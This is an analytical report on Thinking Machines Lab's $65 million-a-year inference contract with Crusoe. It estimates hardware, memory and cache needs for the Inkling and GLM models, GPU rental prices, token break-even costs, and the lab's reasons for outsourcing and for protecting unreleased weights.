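The real 4-bit version is larger than 488 GB. It uses Nvidia's NVFP4 format, in which every group of 16 four-bit numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. This brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. vLLM's engineers also report that the lab compressed only the routed experts and left everything else at 16 bits. From the total and active parameter counts, the routed experts must hold about 956 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 19 billion. The sum is then:

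956 billion × 0.5625 bytes + 19 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 575 GB

This agrees well with the lab's own advice to have at least 600 GB available. The table applies the same method to Inkling-Small.

| Model and format | Weights | Left on one eight-GPU B200 server |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 16-bit | 1,950 GB | Needs two servers |
| Inkling, 8-bit | 975 GB | 465 GB |
| Inkling, 4-bit | 575 GB | 865 GB |
| Inkling-Small, 16-bit | 552 GB | 888 GB |
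| Inkling-Small, 4-bit | 163 GB | 1,277 GB |
| GLM 5.2 or 5.3, 16-bit | 1,506 GB | Needs two servers |
| GLM 5.2 or 5.3, 8-bit | 753 GB | 687 GB |

For 4-bit Inkling, the lab recommends four of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or eight older H200s, and doesn't list the B200. But the B200 is from the same Blackwell generation as the B300 and can also compute directly on four-bit numbers. H200s can store the weights in four bits but have to compute at higher precision. Four B200s would hold the model with about 145 GB to spare, which is tight, so a full server for each copy seems more practical.

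It is easier to tell what hardware GLM needs. The company Inferact has published a 4-bit version of GLM 5.3, which probably takes around 450 GB. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide for GLM-5 on TensorRT LLM* uses one server of eight B200s for either the 8-bit or the 4-bit version of GLM-5, an earlier model of nearly the same size.

Crusoe has not disclosed which formats it uses for the lab. The 4-bit version of Inkling is cheaper to run, because the 16-bit version needs twice as many servers. Compression only slightly reduced the accuracy of Crusoe's public GLM 5.3 endpoint, though it could affect Inkling differently.

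### How much room is left for the cache

Most of the memory left after loading the weights goes to the KV cache. Inkling and GLM need far less cache per token than Llama, but for different reasons.

Inkling limits how far back most of its layers can look. Of its 66 layers, 55 attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and the other 11 attend to the whole context, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures. The local layers can discard older entries, so their share of the cache stops growing after 512 tokens. Only the 11 global layers keep adding to it. These have eight key-value heads, each with 128 numbers per key according to vLLM's serving recipe. If values are the same size, one token takes up:

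2 × 11 layers × 8 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes = 45,056 bytes

The local layers add a fixed 231 MB for each request. Inkling therefore needs about 5.2 GB for a 110,000-token prompt, compared with 36 GB for Llama. If all 66 layers cached every token, the cache would grow 11 times as fast and Inkling would need more memory per token than Llama.

This may even overstate Inkling's needs. In a technical post about running the model on two small Nvidia computers, msuiche, in *Inkling on Two DGX Sparks*, reports that its values have only 64 numbers per head. That would cut the cache by a quarter, to about 34 KB per token. (Nvidia's DGX Spark is a desktop machine and has nothing to do with Crusoe's Spark data centres.)

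GLM instead compresses the entries. Each of its 78 layers stores one set of 576 numbers per token, shared by all 64 attention heads. At two bytes per number, this is about 90 KB per token, or 45 KB at one byte. GLM also uses sparse attention, in which a component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens and picks the 2,048 most relevant for the attention heads to read. This saves time but not memory, because the server still has to store entries for the whole context in case any token becomes relevant later. GLM 5.2 runs the indexer once for every four layers, which Z.ai says cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 2.9 with a 1-million-token context.

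If working memory takes a tenth of the server's memory, one server could hold the cache for about 140 prompts of 110,000 tokens with 4-bit Inkling, or about 100 with 8-bit GLM and an 8-bit cache. The four H100s running Llama had room for three such prompts.

The figure for GLM assumes that the server stores each cache entry only once. Software often divides a model among eight GPUs by giving each GPU some of the attention heads. Inkling's eight global key-value heads can be split this way, but GLM's heads all need the same compressed entries, so every GPU would have to keep a full copy. This probably explains why vLLM's serving recipe, *zai-org/GLM-5.3*, requires an 8-bit cache for GLM to reach its full 1-million-token context on eight B200s. The 8-bit weights leave about 86 GB free on each GPU. A full-length cache takes about 94 GB at 16 bits and 47 GB at 8 bits, so only the 8-bit cache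 fits. To avoid the copies, an operator can assign each request's attention work to a single GPU.

Crusoe's public catalogue offers GLM 5.3 with its full context window but limits GLM 5.2 to 262,000 tokens. The lab's private endpoint could have a different limit.

### What the InfiniBand network carries

Inside a server, each B200 can send about 900 GB per second to the other GPUs over NVLink. For traffic between servers, a typical HGX B200 server has one 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapter per GPU, which carries 50 GB per second, about an eighteenth of NVLink's speed. Operators therefore try to keep the most frequent data transfers between GPUs inside one server.

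A model that doesn't fit on one server can span two with little traffic between them if the operator divides it by layers. For 16-bit Inkling, one server could run the first 33 layers and pass its results to a second, which would run the other 33. The results are 6,144 numbers per token, or about 12 KB, so even a 110,000-token prompt produces only 1.4 GB of traffic. Two servers would have about 930 GB left for cache and working memory, only slightly more than one server has with the 4-bit version.

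Splitting the experts among servers creates much more traffic. Each token's 12 KB has to travel to its chosen experts and back in 64 layers. If all six experts were on other servers, the traffic would be about 9.4 MB per token, nearly 800 times as much as a single handover between layers. Operators sometimes accept the extra traffic because each GPU then holds fewer experts and processes larger batches for each one. This arrangement suits high-volume work, such as generating the synthetic data the two companies are considering, better than a chat with a few users.

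If each copy of Inkling or GLM fits on one server, the network will probably mainly carry caches, either for MemoryAlloy or between separate prefill and decode servers. Inkling's smaller cache takes less time to move. At the 250 GB per second that Crusoe measured on H100 servers, 5.2 GB takes about 0.02 seconds.

### Serving the fine-tuned variants

A fine-tuned variant may need almost no extra memory or an entire server, depending on how the lab trained it. Tinker customises a model by attaching add-ons to it, as SiliconANGLE reported. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Training leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. If a layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the customised layer computes:

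Wx + B(Ax)

A and B are thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W. If W is 6,144 by 6,144, it contains about 38 million numbers. The rank determines how thin A and B are, and at a rank of 32 they contain about 393,000 numbers in total, or 1% as many as W. The pair is part of an adapter, the set of corrections that defines one variant.

A server can keep one copy of Inkling and many adapters. When requests for several variants arrive together, the server multiplies all their inputs by W in one batch, then adds each variant's correction. It reads the large weights only once, so variants with little traffic can share the cost of running the model.

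The number of variants that fit depends on which weights the lab adapts. Judging by Inkling's dimensions, a rank-32 adapter for the attention weights alone would take about 0.2 GB, so 100 variants would need about 20 GB. Adapting every routed expert at the same rank would take nearly 30 GB per variant, so fewer than 30 variants would fill the server's remaining memory. A lower rank on the experts would use less memory, perhaps with some loss of quality.

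Some variants need a full copy anyway. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so there is no small correction to attach, and Nvidia's documentation describes software that can train Inkling this way. An adapter made for GLM 5.2 also can't simply move to 5.3, because the lab trained it to correct different weights. For a busy variant, an operator may fuse the adapter into the model by permanently adding the product of B and A to W. This removes the extra computation but produces a complete new set of weights. Crusoe offers both options on its Self-Serve tier and recommends shared adapters for comparing versions and fused models for production.

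Neither company has described the lab's variants in this detail. A handful of adapters would barely affect the size of the cluster, while ten fully fine-tuned copies of Inkling would need about ten servers even with no users. Many small variants would also benefit less from MemoryAlloy than one popular model, because each generally needs its own cache.

### The Spark sites

The claim that most of the lab's chips will sit in Spark data centres comes from 金融界's short report. The Chinese site 观点网 compiled it from public information and didn't say where Menard made the remark, but the claim fits what Crusoe executives have said elsewhere. In February, Menard told Albergotti that the company wanted many small inference sites around the country. In September, ServerNews, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that Crusoe expects most of its cloud computing to run in Spark units.

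A Spark unit is a data centre that Crusoe builds in a factory and delivers by truck, with power equipment, cooling, server racks, fire suppression and remote monitoring already installed. Crusoe (2026) says it can deliver one in as little as three months, and that customers can use units singly or in clusters of up to hundreds of megawatts. In March 2026, the company announced a 352,000-square-foot factory for the units in Brighton, Colorado. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, said that a factory outside Denver could eventually make up to a gigawatt of Spark capacity a year, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026). At one megawatt each, that would be about 1,000 units.

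Crusoe says the units can run on grid electricity, natural gas, small nuclear reactors, or solar panels with batteries. It already operates some in Reno, Nevada, on solar power and second-hand electric-car batteries. In March, Crusoe (2026) expected the new factory to finish its first modules in the third quarter, which ended a week after the deal became public. Since the lab had apparently moved into production by then, its first servers may well be in older units or a conventional data centre. Crusoe has not disclosed where those servers are.

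The current design uses air cooling, which is enough for HGX B200 servers. Crusoe planned a separate liquid-cooled version for the second half of 2026, for newer chips that draw more power per rack. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the lab's B200s will use it.

金融界 gives the size of a Spark unit as one megawatt, but the summary of a Menard interview by the technology broadcaster theCUBE describes a Spark as delivering half a megawatt of compute. The larger figure may include cooling and other equipment, or refer to a newer design or a site with two modules. At 14.3 kW per server, a full megawatt for computing would supply at most about 70 servers (560 GPUs), and half a megawatt about 35 (280 GPUs). Switches and storage would reduce both numbers somewhat.

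Either size is plenty for inference. Each copy of 4-bit Inkling needs one server and can answer requests independently. Thirty-five servers could hold 35 copies, and Crusoe could add more at another site without a fast network between the sites. If one site failed, the other could take over its traffic, provided it had enough spare capacity.

Training a leading model is much harder to divide. All the chips work on the same weights and must combine their adjustments after each step, so slow links or a single faulty machine can hold up the whole run. Developers therefore put tens or hundreds of thousands of chips on one campus with a very large power supply. Lochmiller told The Wall Street Journal that inference doesn't need a site like Abilene, which has about 2.1 gigawatts of planned capacity, and that using one "can be a bit of overkill."

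Crusoe also promotes small sites as a way to get closer to users, but this probably matters less for the lab. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. That delay could be noticeable in a live voice conversation with Inkling, but it makes no practical difference to GLM 5.3, which took 41 seconds to begin its answer on Crusoe's public endpoint. The stronger argument for Spark is that Crusoe can install it quickly wherever power is available.

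Splitting the service among sites also has drawbacks. Moving a long conversation to another site means transferring its cache or repeating the prefill, and small sites have less spare capacity for sudden peaks. These problems would be minor if the lab's whole cluster fit into one or two units, which depends on how many GPUs the $65 million pays for.

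## How much computing does $65 million a year buy?

The fee probably pays for about 1,000 B200 chips, which would fill 125 servers and draw about 1.8 megawatts. This is an independent estimate from market prices, because neither company has published the size of the cluster or the price per chip. The estimate could easily be off by a third, and at the low prices possible under a long contract, the fee could pay for nearly twice as many chips.

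A year has 8,760 hours, so $65 million comes to about $7,420 an hour. Dividing that by the price of a GPU-hour gives the number of GPUs the lab could rent around the clock, but the right price is hard to find.

### What a B200 cost in September 2026

The highest plausible figure is $8.50, Crusoe's public price in autumn 2026. Runpod, a competing cloud company, lists it as Crusoe's on-demand rate for a B200 on 16 October, although the same passage says that Crusoe quotes B200 prices only on request. The figure is probably right, because Crusoe's own November price list includes a GPU at $8.50, and Nebius, a rival neocloud, charges the same for a B200.

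Crusoe may not have had this price when it negotiated with the lab. It still had not published a B200 rate at the end of August, according to another Runpod comparison. Nebius charged $7.15 until 1 October, a week after the deal became public, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

These are also on-demand prices, for customers who can leave at any time. A company that commits to a year of steady use would expect to pay less, but estimates of the discount vary widely:

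- Silicon Data (2026), which tracks computing prices, found in April that long contracts were hardly cheaper than on-demand rental and sometimes cost more, because buyers wanted to be sure of getting chips.
- Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) put the B200's one-year price in August at 98% of its one-month price, and its three-year price at 69%. These are analysts' estimates, not offers that a customer could accept.
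- Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a much larger gap for the newer B300 in November, with a median of $5.02 reserved and $9.32 on demand. The two medians come from different groups of providers, and the reserved one mixes contracts of different lengths.

The most useful price figure is Silicon Data's for early August, which *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reported as $5.50 to $5.80 an hour to rent a B200. Ornn's one-year discount would lower that to about $5.40 to $5.70. Prices then kept rising. Silicon Data's figures for 12-month contracts rose 22% between May and November, or about 3% a month, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. A one-year contract signed in late September would therefore have cost roughly $5.50 to $6 per GPU-hour, and $5.75 is a reasonable middle value.

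That value is uncertain because price indexes for the B200 differ. Tunguz (2026) cites an Ornn index that rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68 for April, while Silicon Data already put the price just under $5 in January. Providers also bundle different networking, support and contract terms with the same chip. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily B200 prices in December, cites these differences as one reason the cost of comparable capacity is hard to judge.

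The date the two companies set the price could matter as much as the length of the contract. In June, the head of the inference company Baseten said its cloud suppliers had announced that they would raise B200 lease prices by about 94% when its contracts came up for renewal in October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). A customer who locked in a price in the spring could therefore have been paying about half as much as one who signed in the autumn. The lab was apparently using Crusoe's service before the announcement, so it may have agreed a price earlier in the year.

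### From dollars to servers and megawatts

The table assumes that the whole fee pays for GPUs running all year. It uses the maximum power of about 14.3 kW per eight-GPU server and rounds up the number of Spark units. The last two columns use the two published sizes of a Spark.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPUs | Servers | Server power | 1 MW Spark units | 0.5 MW Spark units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
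| $8.50 (Crusoe's on-demand price) | 870 | 109 | 1.6 MW | 2 | 4 |
| $5.75 (likely one-year price) | 1,290 | 161 | 2.3 MW | 3 | 5 |
| $5.00 | 1,480 | 185 | 2.6 MW | 3 | 6 |
| $4.00 (near a three-year price) | 1,860 | 232 | 3.3 MW | 4 | 7 |

The $4 case comes from applying Ornn's three-year discount to Silicon Data's August price. It is plausible only if the "annual agreement" runs for several years or the lab secured its price before the spring increase.

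At $5.75 per GPU-hour, the table shows 1,290 GPUs, but the fee also has to cover running the serving software and tuning it for the lab's models. Ten engineers at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, or about 8% of the annual fee. The service-level agreement also adds costs, since a provider that promises availability needs spare servers in case others fail. Crusoe presumably also wants a higher margin than it would earn on bare chips.

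Crusoe publishes no price for a Tailored Deployment, so the size of this extra charge is a guess. If it is a quarter of the annual fee, the remaining $48.75 million would rent about 970 GPUs for a year at $5.75 an hour. If it is a tenth, the lab would get about 1,160. At Crusoe's full on-demand price, with a quarter of the fee going to services, the lab would get only about 650, but a customer of this size is unlikely to pay both the public rate and a large service charge.

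About 1,000 GPUs is therefore a fair central estimate. They would fit into two one-megawatt Spark units or four half-megawatt ones, and each of their 125 servers could hold one copy of the largest Inkling model in its 4-bit format. They would draw about 0.2% as much power as the gigawatt of newer machines that the lab plans to deploy with NVIDIA. The estimate is an average over the year, so the cluster could have started smaller and grown.

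The same money may buy a different number of chips if the lab renews. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns and rents AI chips, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large blocks with fast networks. An inference cluster of 1,000 GPUs is in the smaller, cheaper group. But in November the B200's price was still well above its May level, so it is too early to expect a cheap renewal.

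### How many tokens the money would buy

Crusoe also sells GLM 5.3 by the token on its Serverless tier, which gives another way to measure the contract. In November 2026, a million tokens cost $4.40 for output, $1.40 for input and $0.26 for input already in the server's cache. At the output price, $65 million a year would buy about 14.8 trillion tokens, or 468,000 a second. The yearly total is about a third of the number of tokens in Inkling's main training run.

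Real requests also contain input, and the ratio of input to output changes how many tokens $65 million buys. Suppose a chat service reads three tokens for each one it writes, with none of the input cached. Each million output tokens then costs $8.60 including the input, and the money buys 7.6 trillion output tokens and 22.7 trillion input tokens. A coding agent might read 50,000 tokens to write 500. If 94% of that input comes from the cache, the share that Qiao and colleagues calculated for their coding sessions, each million output tokens costs about $37 including the input. The $65 million then buys 1.7 trillion output tokens and 175 trillion input tokens.

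These totals are what the lab could buy from Crusoe's public service, and the dedicated cluster may produce more or less. They are also based on GLM prices. Crusoe has no public token price for Inkling, but the largest Inkling model uses about as many parameters per token as GLM and might cost a similar amount to run.

### When a dedicated GPU is cheaper

A dedicated GPU is cheaper than paying by the token if its output, in tokens per second, exceeds this break-even speed:

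P × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × C)

P is the price of a GPU-hour, and C is what the per-token service would charge for a million output tokens and the accompanying input. If P is $8.50 and C is $4.40, ignoring input, the result is 537 tokens per second per GPU. The other cases use the traffic described above.

| Traffic | C | At $4.00 an hour | At $5.75 an hour | At $8.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
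| Output only | $4.40 | 253 | 363 | 537 |
| Chat, three input tokens per output token | $8.60 | 129 | 186 | 274 |
| Coding agent, 94% of input cached | $37.24 | 30 | 43 | 63 |

If the lab has 1,000 GPUs, it pays $7.42 per GPU-hour, including all services, and would break even on output tokens alone at 468 tokens per second per GPU.

Input lowers the break-even speed because a customer paying per token is charged for it separately, while a customer with its own GPUs pays nothing extra. But those GPUs still have to process the input, which leaves them less time to generate output. Without caching, the agent's traffic would cost $144 per million output tokens on the public service, and a GPU at $5.75 an hour would break even at only 11 output tokens per second. Crusoe's discount on cached tokens raises that to 43, but caching also means the dedicated GPU has to process only 6% of the input,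 so it has far more time to generate output.

The speeds in the table are averages over every hour, including nights and weekends, so idle time raises the threshold. If traffic keeps the chips busy only 40% of the time, a GPU at $5.75 has to write about 910 tokens per second while it works, instead of 363. The batch work that the two companies are considering would help fill the quiet hours. Generating long synthetic texts from short prompts is close to the output-only case, which has the highest threshold, but the operator can run this work in very large batches.

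### Can a B200 write that fast?

Ornn Data calculated the cost of running two smaller models on rented B200s, using published throughput measurements and rental prices from 1 September. The models were Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, and GPT-OSS-120B, which Crusoe also used in its tests.

| Model on a B200 | Cost per million output tokens, full use | Cost per million output tokens, base case |
|---|---|---|
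| Llama 2 70B | $0.16 | $0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.15 | $0.47 |

Full use means offline work with no spare capacity. The base case is closer to a live service, which has to answer promptly and can't keep its GPUs busy all the time, so it costs two to three times as much per token. At about $5.75 per GPU-hour, these costs imply roughly 10,000 output tokens per second for each GPU in full use and 3,400 to 4,100 in the base case.

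GLM 5.3 would be much slower than GPT-OSS-120B because it has nearly eight times as many active parameters. If speed fell in proportion, a B200 would generate about 430 tokens per second in the base case and 1,360 in full use. Both are above the 363 needed if the lab pays $5.75, but the base case is below the 468 needed at $7.42. This scaling is crude because it ignores the traffic between GPUs that a 753-billion-parameter model requires and the differences in how the two models handle attention.

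Memory speed provides a separate check on the figure of 363 tokens per second per GPU. Eight B200s can together read 64 TB per second, so one pass through GLM's 753 GB of 8-bit weights takes at least 11.8 milliseconds, which allows about 85 passes per second. At 363 tokens per second per GPU, or about 2,900 for the server, each pass has to produce 34 tokens. Without speculative decoding, the server has to process 34 requests at once, or nearly 70 if the software achieves half the theoretical speed. A server has room for the caches of about 100 long prompts, so memory capacity wouldn't prevent this, but the lab would need enough traffic to keep that many requests running on every server.

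Long prompts don't seem to reverse the result. In the Qwen test by Mayers, Levy and Yair, with 8,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, each H100 generated up to about 840 tokens per second. Qwen uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so the same scaling would give GLM about 63 tokens per second on an H100. A B200 should be faster. Without caching, requests of this size would cost about $48 per million output tokens at GLM's public prices, so a GPU at $5.75 an hour would break even at only 33 tokens per second.

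Vendors' best-case figures are a poor guide to actual costs. NVIDIA advertises costs as low as two cents per million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B on the B200, less than a seventh of Ornn's figure for the same model and chip at full use. An operator with strict response times and uneven traffic would have much higher costs than NVIDIA advertises.

On these estimates, dedicated B200s should cost the lab less than buying tokens at Crusoe's public price if they stay reasonably busy, and more if they spend most of the day idle. A customer spending $65 million could probably negotiate a discount on tokens too, which would make any saving from dedicated B200s smaller. A 30% discount would raise every threshold in the break-even table by 43%, from 363 to about 520 tokens per second in the output-only case at $5.75.

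## Why does Thinking Machines Lab rent inference when it has larger computing deals?

Thinking Machines Lab rents newer chips from Google under a deal reportedly worth billions of dollars, and it plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of even newer machines with Nvidia. Crusoe's cluster is tiny by comparison, but the lab probably bought from Crusoe because Crusoe runs the models as well as the machines, which saves the lab's engineers time and leaves its best chips free for training.

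### The Google and Nvidia deals

| | Google Cloud | Nvidia | Crusoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Chips | GB300 | Vera Rubin | B200 |
| Reported size | "Single-digit billions" of dollars | At least 1 gigawatt | $65 million a year, perhaps 1.8 megawatts |
| Purpose | Unspecified workloads | Training, and platforms for customisable AI | Running Inkling, GLM and fine-tuned variants |
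| Availability | Already in use in April 2026 | First systems targeted for early 2027 | Apparently in production by September 2026 |
| Who runs the models | Probably the lab | Not disclosed | Crusoe |

The Google deal expanded an existing relationship. The lab already kept data in Google's storage and database services and used a Google tool that repairs some cluster faults automatically. SiliconANGLE reported that the lab would move some of its work to Google's A4X Max machines, which use Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems, and that the lab was one of the first customers to use these machines. An unnamed source gave TechCrunch the price. Even $1 billion would be 15 times Crusoe's annual fee, though the Google price might cover several years.

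Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on GB300 NVL72 systems. They may well have been Google's, but the lab did not name their owner.

The Nvidia partnership is much larger and much less certain. Thinking Machines Lab aimed to begin deploying Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after the GB300, in early 2027, but did not publish a price, a site or a schedule for reaching the full gigawatt. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* said the deal committed the lab to using the computing. But The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup* called the terms vague, and cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build.

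The lab has nowhere near that much money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September the lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. The figures came from an investor's briefing to its own backers, so they don't show that the round had closed. Even if it closes, it would cover only about a tenth of the cost of building a gigawatt. Other companies will probably have to finance most of the capacity and rent it to the lab, and it will probably arrive in stages. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have changed the target date or confirmed that installation had begun.

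### What the lab needs inference for

Tinker, the lab's service for customising open models, lets developers control training without managing chips. A developer writes a short program that sends examples to Tinker. The forward_backward command calculates how the model's weights should change, and optim_step changes them. Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* compares the service to managed training infrastructure for researchers rather than a tool for people who don't code.

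Training on Tinker can involve a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The lab used more than 30 million attempts to train Inkling this way. Tinker's customers also need inference to test and use their models. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the lab opened the service to everyone in December 2025 and added an OpenAI-compatible interface that lets developers query a model even while it is still training. One customer, the forecasting company Mantic, trains models to predict world events, as described in the lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

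The lab gives away Inkling's weights and hopes to earn money by hosting the model through Tinker, according to *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* in The Indian Express. LLM Reference, a site that tracks models and prices, lists Inkling on Tinker at $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens. If customers sent three input tokens for each output token, the lab would need to sell about 6.3 trillion output tokens a year to take in $65 million. That is roughly 200 output tokens per second from each of 1,000 GPUs, so Tinker would need heavy use for its revenue alone to cover the cluster's cost.

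The lab has other traffic too. It says it tested early versions of Inkling 2 Small on the coding service OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha. It is also developing a system for live voice and video conversations, in which Inkling does the slower reasoning in the background.

Finished models are probably easier to run at Crusoe than models still in reinforcement learning, whose weights keep changing. During that training, the training machines must keep sending the new weights to the servers that generate the model's attempts. Sending a small adapter might take only seconds, but sending a full copy of Inkling between distant sites after every step would be impractical.

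### Why serve GLM as well as Inkling?

Tinker routinely runs other companies' models. It launched with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and Sacra also lists DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2. A customer looking for the best starting point for a particular job may not choose Inkling, and Thinking Machines can charge for the work either way. Many Tinker customers could therefore want GLM, though neither Thinking Machines nor Crusoe has said whether the GLM models at Crusoe are for Tinker.

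The lab's own comparison from July shows why it might want GLM 5.2:

| Test | What it measures | Inkling | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Computer tasks using a command line | 63.8% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software | 54.3% | 62.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Difficult academic questions | 29.7% | 40.1% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 79.8% | 73.3% |
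| SimpleQA Verified | Factual recall | 43.9% | 38.1% |

GLM was much better at coding and difficult reasoning, while Inkling was better at following instructions and recalling facts. Inkling can also process images and audio. A service with both models could send each request to the model better suited to it. The lab's staff could also use GLM, for example to write code or grade other models' answers.

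GLM may become less useful to the lab as its own models improve. In a test of writing fast GPU code, the lab's Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 of 69 tasks, compared with 52.5 for GLM 5.3 and 42 for GLM 5.2. The lab ran this comparison after it signed with Crusoe. If its customers see similar results, it could run Inkling on some of the GLM servers.

### Why the lab chose Crusoe

Ott, from the lab, mentioned cost efficiency as a reason for the deal, and Menard, from Crusoe, emphasised the time it saves the lab's engineers. Outsiders have inferred two other plausible motives, a shortage of chips before the Nvidia machines arrive and a wish for a second supplier, but neither Ott nor Menard mentioned them.

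Saving engineers' time is the best-supported explanation. The lab had about 120 employees in March, according to Axios, and roughly 200 by July, according to The Indian Express. Three co-founders, including its chief technology officer, had left by the end of January. With this fairly small staff, the lab trains its own models, runs Tinker and develops the live conversation system. When it launched Inkling, it relied on outside specialists, including Inferact for vLLM and RadixArk for SGLang, to get the model working in serving software.

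But Crusoe can't fully replace the lab's serving team, because Tinker had an inference interface long before this deal. The lab would also save little on salaries compared with the $65 million, perhaps $5 million a year for ten engineers. The greater benefit is that the lab can expand its service without first recruiting them.

The lab may also have needed more chips quickly. Axios reported in July that it was already training more powerful successors to Inkling, and it released the first of them in November. Serving users of the first Inkling on its GB300s during those months would have left fewer GB300s for training. The links between the GPUs in a GB300 system are valuable for training, while a copy of 4-bit Inkling can run on a single B200 server. Training on GB300s and running inference on B200s is therefore a reasonable division of work, but not the only one, since large mixture-of-experts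 models can also benefit from those links during inference.

A chip shortage would explain why the lab went to Crusoe rather than renting another thousand GPUs from Google only if Google had none available on acceptable terms. The contract runs for a year from September 2026, well past the target date for the first Vera Rubin systems, so the timing doesn't suggest that it is only a stopgap. Those systems could still make Crusoe less necessary later, because the Nvidia partnership covers serving as well as training.

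The evidence on cost is weaker, because Ott gave no figures. Merge's *GLM 5.2* lists seven providers of that model, which charge between $3.30 and $4.50 per million output tokens. Z.ai, the model's developer, charges the least. At $3.30, the dedicated cluster would have to generate about 625 output tokens per second per GPU to break even, ignoring input, compared with 468 at Crusoe's GLM 5.3 price of $4.40. The lab might not want to send its users' data to Z.ai, but other providers also charge less than $4.40.

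The cost of serving fine-tuned models is harder to compare, because a provider that sells only the standard version can't serve them. For these models, the lab's alternatives are to rent GPUs and run them itself or to pay another company for a custom service. Crusoe could be cheaper than running them in-house if its software generates many more tokens per chip than the lab could, but neither company has published a test on Inkling.

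The deal is of limited use as insurance. A thousand B200s could keep some of the lab's products running during an outage at Google, but couldn't take over a large training run. All three deals also depend on Nvidia chips, so Crusoe offers no protection against a problem with Nvidia's supply. And the lab already had other options for Inkling, which customers could use at launch through Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten. Having a second supplier was probably a side benefit of the deal rather than the reason for it.

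### The case against outsourcing

A company that outsources inference depends on its provider to keep its own products running. Under Crusoe's standard cloud terms, which took effect on 29 July, Crusoe can end the agreement without cause with 30 days' notice, and can discontinue a service with 90 days' notice unless it offers a similar replacement (Crusoe, 2026). A customer paying $65 million a year almost certainly negotiated its own contract, so these terms only suggest where the talks may have started.

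The standard terms also limit compensation. Neither side can claim lost revenue or profits, and damages generally can't exceed the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the lab paid in equal monthly instalments, Crusoe's maximum liability after one month would be about $5.4 million. An outage could cost the lab more than that if it drove away Tinker customers.

The lab can reduce its dependence on Crusoe because the models are portable. Inkling runs on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, and GLM also runs on open-source software. The lab could copy the weights to another provider and redirect its requests there. It would lose Crusoe's shared cache and model-specific tuning, so it might need more chips for the same traffic until its engineers or the new provider had tuned the system. Keeping a small copy of the service running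 elsewhere would make the move much faster, at some extra cost.

Tinker raises another problem because its users are the lab's customers, not its staff. Crusoe's standard terms prohibit resale but let a customer build the service into an application with substantial value of its own. Tinker's training tools would seem to meet that test, but simply passing requests to an unmodified GLM model might not. Crusoe can also suspend all or part of a service if a customer doesn't correct a breach of its usage policy within 24 hours. The lab would want a contract that lets Crusoe block one abusive user without cutting off everyone else.

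The lab also gives up some control over how its models behave. Two providers running the same weights can produce different answers because their compression, formatting or settings differ. Moonshot released a test suite with Kimi K2.6 for checking whether providers were running it correctly, according to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*. Thinking Machines Lab could run similar tests on Crusoe's endpoint, and a Tailored Deployment gives it more control over the settings than a shared public service would. Small numerical differences matter more in reinforcement learning, where training uses the probability that the model assigned to each token. This is another reason for the lab to keep that work on its own system.

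Crusoe's profit margin is a less persuasive objection to renting inference. If the lab rented chips from Google instead, it would pay Google a margin too, and it would need its own engineers to run the models. Competition among GLM providers also limits how much Crusoe can charge, because the lab can compare their prices for the same model. That pressure is weaker for heavily customised models, which are harder to move to another provider.

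### Protecting private weights and data

The models Crusoe named in the announcement have public weights, so an attacker would gain little by stealing them. Theft is a greater risk with unreleased models. The lab first offered Inkling 2 Small through Tinker with closed weights and planned to publish them a week later, after outside safety testing.

This was part of a policy set out in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which lets the lab host a model before releasing it, monitor how people use it, and withdraw access if necessary. The lab may never release some models. A leak of the weights would permanently remove these controls, because nobody can recall copied weights. Running an unreleased model at Crusoe means trusting that company's staff, buildings and software to keep the weights secure. The lab expects these decisions to become more important as its models approach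 the frontier.

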